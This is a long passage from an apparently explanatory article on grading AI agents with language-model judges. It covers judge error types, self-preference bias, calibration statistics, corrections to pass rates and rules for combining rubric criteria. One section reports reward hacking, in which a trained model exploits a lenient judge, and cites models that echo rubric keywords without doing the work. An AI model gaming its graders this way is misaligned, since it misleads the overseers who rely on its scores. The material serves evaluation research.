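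Stricter instructions had mixed effects. A prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points on coding runs and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six models in this test, is an exception. The tests of voting, batching and prompts used a fifth of the data. If that subset had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, it contained only about 30 unmet coding criteria, so a few changed verdicts could shift a score by several points.

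### Three ways to give undeserved credit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) collected 53,447 errors made by language-model judges. The researchers trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using a judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in two training runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in the other two. Three stronger models then graded the same answers, and the researchers counted an error whenever the judge newly credited a criterion that all three rejected. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each error in a sentence, and the researchers clustered these descriptions into three groups.

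The shares below are theirs, and the examples apply the same errors to the invented airline:

| Error | Share | Criterion | Message that a judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The agent states the change fee and the new departure time | "The change fee is $75." |
| Treating an implied claim as stated | 34.6% | The agent says that the 24-hour period for cancelling has passed | "You bought this nineteen days ago, so I can't refund it." |
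| Accepting a related claim as the required one | 29.4% | The agent says that the fare is non-refundable | "This fare can't be transferred to another passenger." |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. In the second row, for example, most customers would understand the message, and a rubric author who thinks that is enough should reword the criterion.

RuVerBench has real cases that fit the same descriptions. One criterion required a coding agent to combine similar tests into a single test with varying inputs. GPT-5.4 passed an agent because it had combined some of them, though other repetitive tests remained. Another criterion required the agent to read a file before editing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed an agent that hadn't, reasoning that the agent had just created the file and already knew its contents. A third required a table row to give a study's title, its F-test and its findings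 on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. The grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so repeating it may not help much. Splitting compound criteria is more likely to fix the most common error.

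The shares may be different for ordinary agents, because training rewarded this model for whatever its judge would accept. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel also consists of models, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a cruder way to exploit a judge: the model repeats the rubric's keywords without doing the work, for example by writing that it has ensured safety.

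Mahmoud and colleagues counted only undeserved credit, but judges also add requirements of their own. One answer in RuVerBench described GitHub filters that catch matches with public code. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer because it didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard, although the annotators had not required this.

Even an accurate judge can't make up for a missing criterion. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

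### Judges that favour their own work

A judge may also be more lenient with its own answers than with other models'. To measure this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, start with the overestimation rate $O(J,G)$. This is the share of the criteria that model $G$ really failed but judge $J$ passed. They then compare the judge's rate for its own work with its average rate for the set $U$ of models from other families:

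$$\text{self-preference ratio}=\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{G\in U}O(J,G)}$$

A judge that passes 6% of its own failed outputs and 4% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that it passed both at the same rate.

The researchers used two benchmarks that code can grade, so that they would know which criteria the models really failed. On IFEval, which has simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, the judges predicted whether a program would pass each of its tests. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8.

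GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It rarely passed other models' failures, so even a modest rate of passing its own would produce a high ratio. Some of the effect may also come from misunderstanding rather than favoritism, though both inflate the score. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program will probably misread it again when judging.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria and no answer key. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference and found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. The bias was stronger for criteria that penalise a fault, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals. Some judges scored their own responses more harshly than those of other models, including Llama 4 Maverick,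 which had a ratio of 0.71. On IFEval, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to rule out a judge's bias towards its own answers. The benchmark tests whether models can learn from unfamiliar material in the prompt, and has 1,899 tasks and 31,607 criteria. GPT-5.1 judges all the answers and also has the highest score, 23.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. To check for bias, the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-3-Max judge answers. Both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time, and the researchers concluded that GPT-5.1 showed no noticeable bias towards itself.

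That check is weaker than it sounds. Dou and colleagues don't say whether the 90% refers to criteria or whole tasks. If it refers to tasks, a judge that marked every task as failed would agree with GPT-5.1 about 83% of the time, because the models solved only 17.2% of tasks on average. The direction of the disagreements also matters more than their number. If GPT-5.1 passed its own answers more often than the other judges did, but judged other models' answers the same way, its 2.6-point lead could disappear. In a second check, annotators found more than 90% of GPT-5.1's judgments on 100 answers to be correct, but they could see its explanations, which may have swayed them.

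### Whether models should decide scores

One could conclude that models may help write checks but should never decide a score. SWE-ABS takes this approach for coding benchmarks. Models write its extra tests, but only the result of running them determines whether a patch passes. A model judge's mistakes are harder to find than a faulty test, and they change when the company updates the model. Some are also serious, such as those of the judges that passed most of the forbidden writes in tau2-bench.

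Supporters of language-model judges say that open-ended work leaves no alternative. Dou and colleagues argue that fixed rules can't reliably grade CL-bench's tasks, because many have several correct solutions or answers that are hard to check by rule. Many of the banking criteria would also be hard to check with code, such as whether the stated reasons for an acquisition fit the analysis.

People could do the grading instead, but they cost much more. Labelling RuVerBench took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per criterion, which comes to roughly $10 at the rate Peng and colleagues assume. Gandalf cost about 0.4 cents per criterion on the banking tasks. The datasets differ, but the gap is so large that human grading is realistic for a sample of runs and hardly ever for every run of every agent.

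The ban on model scoring therefore seems too strict as a general rule. It makes sense for criteria that code can check, such as whether a booking changed, because a judge could introduce errors on questions that have a definite answer. For other criteria, a designer can use a judge from a different model family than the agents, give it access to the real files, and publish its part of the score separately. The designer can then measure the judge's errors against human labels and use them to correct the score.

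The case for using language-model judges is strongest for subjective criteria, where there is the least evidence about how well they perform. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preferences or that annotators couldn't settle from the material, and the banking rubrics consist of specific yes-or-no requirements. An accuracy of 90% on criteria like these is weak evidence of how well the same judge would decide whether the airline's agent explained the fee "clearly".

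## Calibrating a verifier against human labels

A verifier is calibrated when someone has measured its error rates against human labels and used them to set its threshold or correct its scores. The starting point is a table that compares the two sets of verdicts. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* gives these average counts for Agent-as-a-Judge, the least accurate of the four judges on the banking tasks:

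| | Bankers: met | Bankers: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 1,474 | 296 | 1,770 |
| **Judge: unmet** | 159 | 535 | 694 |
| **Total** | 1,633 | 831 | 2,464 |

The usual measures of accuracy all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Share of all verdicts that match: (1,474 + 535)/2,464 | 81.5% |
| Sensitivity | Share of met criteria that the judge passes: 1,474/1,633 | 90.3% |
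| Specificity | Share of unmet criteria that the judge fails: 535/831 | 64.4% |
| Precision (unmet) | 535/694 | 77.1% |
| Recall (unmet) | 535/831 | 64.4% |
| F1 (unmet) | 2 × 0.771 × 0.644/(0.771 + 0.644) | 0.70 |
| Cohen's kappa | Worked out below | 0.57 |

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which verdict counts as the target. Here, as in the earlier comparison of judges, the target is "unmet", so recall equals the specificity calculated with "met" as the target. The judge missed more than a third of the faults despite 81.5% agreement with the human labels.

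### Agreement and the base rate

Cohen's kappa removes the credit that a judge gets just for saying "met" when most criteria are met. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says "met", then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In the table, the judge's label is "met" 71.8% of the time and the bankers' label is "met" 66.3% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.718 × 0.663 + 0.282 × 0.337 = 0.571, and kappa is (0.815 − 0.571)/(1 − 0.571) = 0.57. A judge that always labels "met" has a kappa of 0.

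Kappa also depends on the base rate, the share of criteria that are really met. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. If half the criteria are met, it agrees with people 87.5% of the time and its kappa is 0.75. If 95% are met, the same judge's agreement rises to 94.3% but its kappa falls to 0.55.

F1 has a similar problem. Take a verifier that marks every criterion as unmet, and let $p$ be the share that really are. It finds all of them, so its recall is 1, and its precision is $p$:

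$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot p\cdot 1}{p+1}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A useless verifier that marks every criterion as unmet would have an F1 of 0.504 on BankerVerifierBench, where 33.7% of criteria are unmet, and 0.747 on the OpenClaw set, where 59.6% are unmet. Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 on the banking tasks and 0.955 on OpenClaw. If Gandalf had the same error rates as on the banking tasks but OpenClaw's mix of met and unmet criteria, its F1 would have been about 0.90, so the mix alone explains about 0.04 of the 0.09 difference.

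Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two fixed raters who sort every item into categories. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) recommends Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha for ordered levels or missing ratings. Caban examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and related topics, and 26 of them reported no agreement measure that corrects for chance. The share across the field may be lower, because Caban chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure and a few had no ratings to compare.

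### Correcting a pass rate

Sensitivity and specificity let a researcher work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge's passes include good runs that it accepts and bad runs that it fails to reject, so its observed pass rate is

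$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad runs at the same rate.

Suppose two judges each pass 70% of the runs they grade:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Calculation | (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) | (0.70 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.98 − 1) |
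| Corrected pass rate | 67% | 82% |

The same observed score can therefore hide a 15-point difference. The error also varies with how good the agent is. The lenient judge would score an agent with a true rate of 20% at 35%, and one with a true rate of 90% at 87.5%. Weak agents gain the most, so the gap between these two shrinks from 70 points to 52.5.

### How many labels a correction needs

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, and the correction magnifies any error in them. If people label $m_1$ good runs and $m_0$ bad ones, and the judge grades $n$ others, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

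$$\frac{1}{(q_1+q_0-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

Grading more runs with the judge shrinks only the term that contains $n$. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled runs, the lenient judge's corrected rate of 67% has a 95% margin of about ±5 points, no matter how many runs the judge grades. With ten of each, the margin is ±16 points.

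Those 200 labels could also be used to estimate the pass rate without a judge. For the agent at 67%, human labels alone give a margin of ±6.5 points, so the judge helps. For the agent at 82%, they give ±5.3 points, while the strict judge's correction gives ±6.9. The correction is less precise here because most runs are good and the strict judge is least accurate on good runs. Labelling more good runs and fewer bad ones reduces the correction's margin to ±5.3, which only matches human labels alone. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

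They also show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% before this correction can beat human labels alone, and that this threshold is high enough only when the true pass rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

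With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies it to a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalog. For one catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also can't recover missed defects when the judge flags none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle real transactions, a judge found no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23.

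The variance formula assumes independent labels, but one misread file can cause many wrong verdicts, so 200 criteria from two tasks are less informative than 200 from 50 tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addresses the same problem in comments on scientific papers by resampling whole papers, rather than individual pairs of comments, to calculate its intervals.

### Prediction-powered inference

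Prediction-powered inference corrects the pass rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the runs, and the researcher subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its overall pass rate. In the notation of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, $Y_j$ is the human label for run $j$, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $m$ is the number of labelled runs:

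$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 5,000 runs. On a random sample of 200, it passes 71% and human labelers pass 65%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 6 points from 70% gives an estimate of 64% for all 5,000.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and adds an adjustable share $\lambda$ of what the judge contributes:

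$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\text{human rate on sample}+\lambda\,(\text{judge rate on all runs}-\text{judge rate on sample})$$

In the example this is 65% + λ(70% − 71%). Setting $\lambda=1$ gives 64% as before, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the judge's verdicts and gives 65%. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples even the basic method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they show that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is as precise as any method can be under their assumptions.

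One of those assumptions is that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being scored. Suppose an old labelled set is reused, and half of its runs succeeded. The lenient judge would pass 57.5% of that set, which is 7.5 points too high. Subtracting 7.5 points from the new agent's 70% pass rate gives 62.5%, but its true success rate is 67%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 67%, because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

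PPI++ therefore seems the better choice when people can label a random sample of each agent's runs, and Rogan-Gladen when the labels come from a set with a different success rate. Both need more care if the team picks runs for labelling because they look doubtful. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, and develops a ranking method that lets the plan depend on them.

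### Why two agents may need different corrections

A single judge can be lenient with one agent and strict with another, perhaps because the first writes confident summaries and the second writes terse ones. Suppose both agents have an observed pass rate of 70%, but their true pass rates differ by 15 points. Correcting both with the judge's error rates for the confident agent gives 67% each, which hides the difference.

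Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared corrections on exam questions with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. A judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judge's errors and the rest to compare the models. In biology, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen were:

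| Method | Lead in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. A shared correction divides the uncorrected difference between the two models by J. With Qwen's J of 0.38, the difference went from −12.7 to about −33, so an error that was already in the wrong direction became almost three times as large. Using separate error rates for each model removed this confident mistake, but Gemma's J was only 0.09, which made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

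This case was unusually hard because the judge assessed the reasoning while the answer key recorded only the final choice. If the judge rejected a lucky guess that followed bad reasoning, that counted as a judge error. The models also wrote single answers rather than acting as agents. But agents differ in style too, and there is evidence that some judges favour their own outputs, so it is hard to assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every agent.

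Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, all with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share a correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead.

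### Thresholds and changes of judge

Some judges return a score, perhaps from 0 to 100, and the designer sets a threshold for passing. The lenient and strict judges could be one judge with thresholds of 50 and 80. For every 100 runs by an agent with a true pass rate of 67%, the choice would have these effects:

| Threshold | Observed passes | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 7 | 3 |
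| 80 | 57 | Fewer than 1 | 10 |

The total number of errors is almost the same, so the choice depends on which kind of error does more harm. An airline worried about forbidden refunds would choose a threshold of 80. The designer should pick the threshold on one set of labelled runs and measure the error rates on another, because the threshold that works best on one set does so partly by chance.

Changing the judge model can have a similar effect even if the threshold stays the same. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf marked 66.4% of the banking criteria as met, almost exactly the bankers' 66.3%, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out. With the stricter GPT-6.1-Sol, it marked 56.4% of the same criteria as met. Switching models midway through a leaderboard would therefore have lowered scores by 10 points even though the agents' work had not changed. Applying the old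 model's Rogan-Gladen correction would have increased the error, lowering the figure to about 54%.

If the team has kept its labelled runs, it can test a new judge on those runs without relabelling them. When the agents change, the team also needs fresh labels for some of the new agent's runs, because a newer agent may make subtler mistakes than those in the old set, and the judge may miss more of them.

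### When people disagree

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. The two bankers initially agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. If they made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be wrong on about 4% of the criteria, and even a perfect judge would disagree with each of them that often. The senior reviewer's corrections should have removed some of these mistakes, but probably not all, so some of Gandalf's 9.2% error rate may come from the bankers' mistakes.

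Agreement between people is a useful standard for a judge's kappa. Caban cites a study of tool-using agents in which a substring check had a kappa of 0.049 with people and a GPT-4o-mini judge had a kappa of 0.567. Two people had a kappa of 0.835 with each other, so the judge had room to improve.

Sometimes no such standard exists. In another study that Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, and their agreement was worse than chance (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.203). Correcting a judge towards the average of those ratings would produce a number that looks precise but has no clear meaning. If the experts disagree because they hold different standards, clearer wording won't help, and it seems better to report the pass rate under each standard.

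Showing labellers the judge's verdict can also inflate their agreement with the judge. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labellers towards it. People should label the work before they see the verdict.

### Accurate verdicts and meaningful quality scores

If a judge is right about every criterion, a score of 60% means that the agent met 60% of the criteria. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 60% chance of getting the task right, or that its work is twice as good as work that scores 30%. Calibrating the verdicts can't establish either claim, because that requires comparing the scores with a separate measure of success.

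Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*. Spatial biology measures which genes are active in different parts of a tissue. Each of 24 tasks required an agent to reach a particular scientific conclusion from raw or nearly raw data. In one task, the agent had to identify which patterns of gene activity mark the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. Code checked the final answer exactly. Separately, four model judges applied a rubric about key steps in the analysis, such as choosing the right comparison or avoiding a known trap.

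Only 47 of 792 runs (5.9%) passed the strict check. But of the 770 runs with valid scores from all four judges, 725 (94.2%) had a rubric score above zero. Passing runs averaged 72.2% on the rubric and failing runs 45.8%. A randomly chosen passing run had a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing run about 79% of the time.

In the top tenth of rubric scores, 34.2% of runs passed, which implies a pass rate of only about 3% across the other nine-tenths. Within those nine-tenths, the pass rate didn't rise steadily with the score, but each tenth had perhaps two or three passes, so much of the unevenness could be chance. The top tenth is more informative because runs there were much more likely to pass, though about two-thirds still reached the wrong answer.

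The judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, but they could still share a bias. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using the same controlling software, each passed 8 of 72 runs, yet GPT-5.5 averaged about 63% on the rubric and Gemini 46.5%. After adjusting for the task and the strict pass/fail result, average rubric scores still ranged from 26.8 points below expectation to 11.6 above, depending on the agent's model. All four judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also had the highest rubric scores as agents. Favouritism could explain some of this, but these models may also have analysed the tasks more thoroughly and failed only at the last step. When Diks and colleagues reviewed 75 runs by hand, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic models most often failed at the final decision after doing substantial work.

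The strict check can also reject a valid conclusion that the task's writers didn't anticipate. Diks and colleagues use the strict check for the benchmark score and the rubric to diagnose failures, which seems right. Turning the rubric score into a probability of success would require many more passing runs and a test of whether the same score predicts the same pass rate for different agents.

### Caban's multiplicative limit

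Even perfect verdicts can't rescue a badly designed task. Caban tries to capture this by multiplying the validity of three stages of an evaluation:

$$V_{\text{total}}\le V_1\times V_2\times V_3$$

$V_1$ measures how well the tasks represent the intended ability. $V_2$ measures how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and $V_3$ measures how well the grader agrees with an independent human reference. Values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would limit the total to their product, 0.42.

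Caban calls this a conceptual model rather than a theorem, and it assumes that failures at the three stages are independent. Suppose 30% of tasks are flawed and 25% of verdicts are wrong. If these errors are independent, 52.5% of runs (0.70 × 0.75) have both a sound task and a right verdict. But if all the wrong verdicts are on flawed tasks, the share is 70%, so the product is no longer an upper limit. Such overlap is plausible, since an ambiguous task is also hard to grade.

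The three values also measure different things, so their product has no obvious meaning. $V_1$ is based on the distance between two task distributions, $V_2$ is a correlation between results, and $V_3$ is an agreement measure such as Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement measures also change with the base rate, so the limit could fall when agents improve, even if the grader's error rates stay the same.

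When Caban applied the model to five benchmark settings, $V_3$ was missing for all of them. Three of the four benchmarks use deterministic checks, which have no second rater to disagree with. The fourth, WebArena, partly uses a model judge, but no comparison of that judge with people had been published. Researchers can still compare a deterministic check with human labels, as Lù and colleagues did on web benchmarks, and Caban's procedure calls for such a study.

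At least one of the other values also looks wrong. Caban gives τ-bench's retail tasks a $V_1$ of 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Such an agent passed only 6% of the retail tasks, so the same rule would give 0.94.

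## Combining criteria into a score for one task

Even when every verdict is right, a designer still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose a customer of the invented airline asks to move a trip to 14 June. The agent picks the right flight and charges the correct $75. But before the customer accepts, it mentions only "a small fee", and its confirmation leaves out the departure time. It also cancels the customer's paid seat reservation, which nobody asked it to do. A rubric marks four criteria from 0 to 1:

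| Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The trip is on the requested flight | 4 | 1 |
| The airline charged $75 | 3 | 1 |
| The agent explained the fee before the customer accepted | 2 | 0.25 |
| The confirmation gives the new flight's details | 1 | 0.5 |

### Six rules applied to one run

In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the mark for criterion $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, $W$ is the sum of the weights and $P$ is the number of points deducted.

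| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | $\sum w_i s_i / W$ | 0.80 |
| All criteria | 1 if every $s_i=1$, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Gate, then graded credit | Weighted average if the run passes the gate, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | $\prod s_i^{\,w_i/W}$ | 0.71 |
| Negative points | $(\sum w_i s_i-P)/W$ | 0.50 |
| Weighted tree | Weighted average within each branch, then across branches | 0.67 |

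The weighted average is (4 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.80. It doesn't reflect the lost seat because no criterion covers it. Deducting three points for an unrequested change lowers the score to 0.50. If the designer instead makes "the agent changes only what the customer asked for" a gate, the run scores 0. If the agent had not changed the seat, the run would have scored 0.80 with the gate but still 0 under the all-criteria rule, because two marks are below 1.

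The geometric mean multiplies the marks, so one very low mark pulls down the whole score. If the mark for explaining the fee fell from 0.25 to 0.01, the geometric mean would drop from 0.71 to 0.37, while the weighted average would drop only from 0.80 to 0.75. A mark of 0 would make the geometric mean 0. The geometric mean therefore needs a verifier that is reliable at the bottom of the scale, but model judges often pick a level next to the correct one. When all the criteria are yes-or-no, the geometric mean gives the same result as the all-criteria rule.

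PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, scores each attempt with a weighted tree of requirements. A judge passes or fails the most specific requirements, called leaves, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. In the airline example, suppose the tree has two equally weighted branches, one for the booking and one for communication. The booking branch scores 1 and the communication branch scores (0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33, so the total is their average, 0.67.

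The score from a tree like this is still a weighted average, but the weights depend on the tree's structure. The fee explanation counts for 20% of the score in the flat rubric and 33% in the tree (two-thirds of half). With a tree, an author can add ten more criteria about communication without reducing the weight of the booking. That matters for PaperBench, whose rubrics for 20 papers have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper.

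### When one strength can offset another failure

Suppose another agent books the customer on the wrong flight but does everything else perfectly. It scores 0.60 by the weighted average and 0.71 by the tree, even though the customer can't use the ticket. Both rules let good communication make up for a wrong booking. Negative points also allow this, since an agent can earn enough credit elsewhere to offset a deduction. The all-criteria rule never allows it, and a gate prevents it only for the gated requirement. With the geometric mean, other strengths can partly offset a low mark but not a zero.

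Offsetting is reasonable when the parts of a task are useful separately, or when someone can easily fix the weak part. A report that answers two of three unrelated questions well is still useful, and a person can add a missing departure time in seconds. Offsetting makes much less sense when one failure spoils the rest or causes harm. A designer could use a gate for the flight and the seat, and grade the two communication criteria.

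### Penalties and partial credit in ResearchRubrics

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, combine weights, penalties and partial credit. Their benchmark has 101 research questions, each with 20 to 43 criteria written by people. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and a model judge decides whether a response satisfies it fully, partly or not at all. The score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0}w_i}$$

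where $m_i$ is 1, 0.5 or 0. Only positive weights count in the denominator, so a score can't exceed 100%, however good the response, but it can fall below zero.

One question is whether social media has done more good than harm. In a simplified example with three criteria, a response earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and none of the 3 points for discussing regulation. It loses 2 points for partly meeting a −4 criterion about sweeping claims without citations. Its score is (5 − 2)/8, or 37.5%, where 8 is the total number of positive points available.

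Sharma and colleagues also tried binary marking, which treats "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied", and they describe it as a measure of strict compliance. It is stricter for positive criteria, but it removes the half-penalties for partly satisfied negative criteria. Under binary marking, the same response loses nothing for its sweeping claims and scores 5/8, or 62.5%.

Across the whole benchmark, the stricter effect was larger:

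| Agent | With partial credit | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The agents' ranking stayed the same, and model judges matched human labels much better with two verdicts than with three. Macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the possible verdicts, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating agents any better. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because choosing among three verdicts is harder than choosing between two. The evidence still supports splitting a criterion into yes-or-no parts where possible.

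Sharma and colleagues call criteria with weights of ±4 or ±5 mandatory, but the formula only gives them more weight. In a rubric with two mandatory criteria worth 5 points each and ten optional ones worth 3 each, a response could fail both mandatory criteria and still score 75% (30 of 40 points). They acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish. Reporting the share of mandatory criteria met would distinguish the two.

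### What a gate cost three consulting agents

In May 2026, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, published scores with and without a gate. Three agents each attempted 70 consulting tasks, many with deliberate traps such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. Every run received two kinds of assessment. One was the percentage $V$ of about 15 yes-or-no checks that it passed. The other was a set of marks from 0 to 3, given by a former consultant, for data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format. If $\bar r$ is the average of these five marks, then

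$$\text{relaxed score}=0.5V+0.5\left(\frac{\bar r}{3}\times100\right)$$

The strict score is the same unless any of the five marks is 0, in which case the whole run scores 0.

| Agent | Relaxed score | Strict score | Runs with a zero mark | Total zero marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.51 | 61.44 | 7 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.15 | 52.56 | 21 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.18 | 38.53 | 29 | 62 |

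The gate lowered Claude's score by 11.65 points, Gemini's by 4.59 and o3's by less than 0.1. These drops depended on how much credit the affected runs would otherwise have earned, rather than on the number of zero marks, which was highest for Gemini. All 35 of o3's zeros fell in seven runs, so each of those runs got zero on all five criteria and would have scored almost nothing even without the gate. Claude's affected runs had about two zeros each and would have averaged 28 points without the gate, compared with 15 for Gemini's.

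The order of the agents didn't change, but o3's lead over Claude grew from 11 points to 23. Changing the weights had much less effect. Asthana and colleagues recalculated the strict scores with four other sets of weights, and no agent's average moved by more than 1.5 points. This is unsurprising, because each agent did about as well on the checks as on the consultants' marks.

A gate also makes the score depend heavily on a single judgment. Suppose a run passes 80% of the checks and gets marks of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0. Its relaxed score is 80 and its strict score is 0. If the consultant had given a 1 instead of the 0, both scores would be 83. A run with the same 80% on the checks and five marks of 1 gets 57 under both rules, so under the strict rule it outscores the run with four perfect marks and a 0. One consultant marked each run and a second reviewed the marks without producing an independent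 set, so nobody knows how often two consultants would disagree about a zero.

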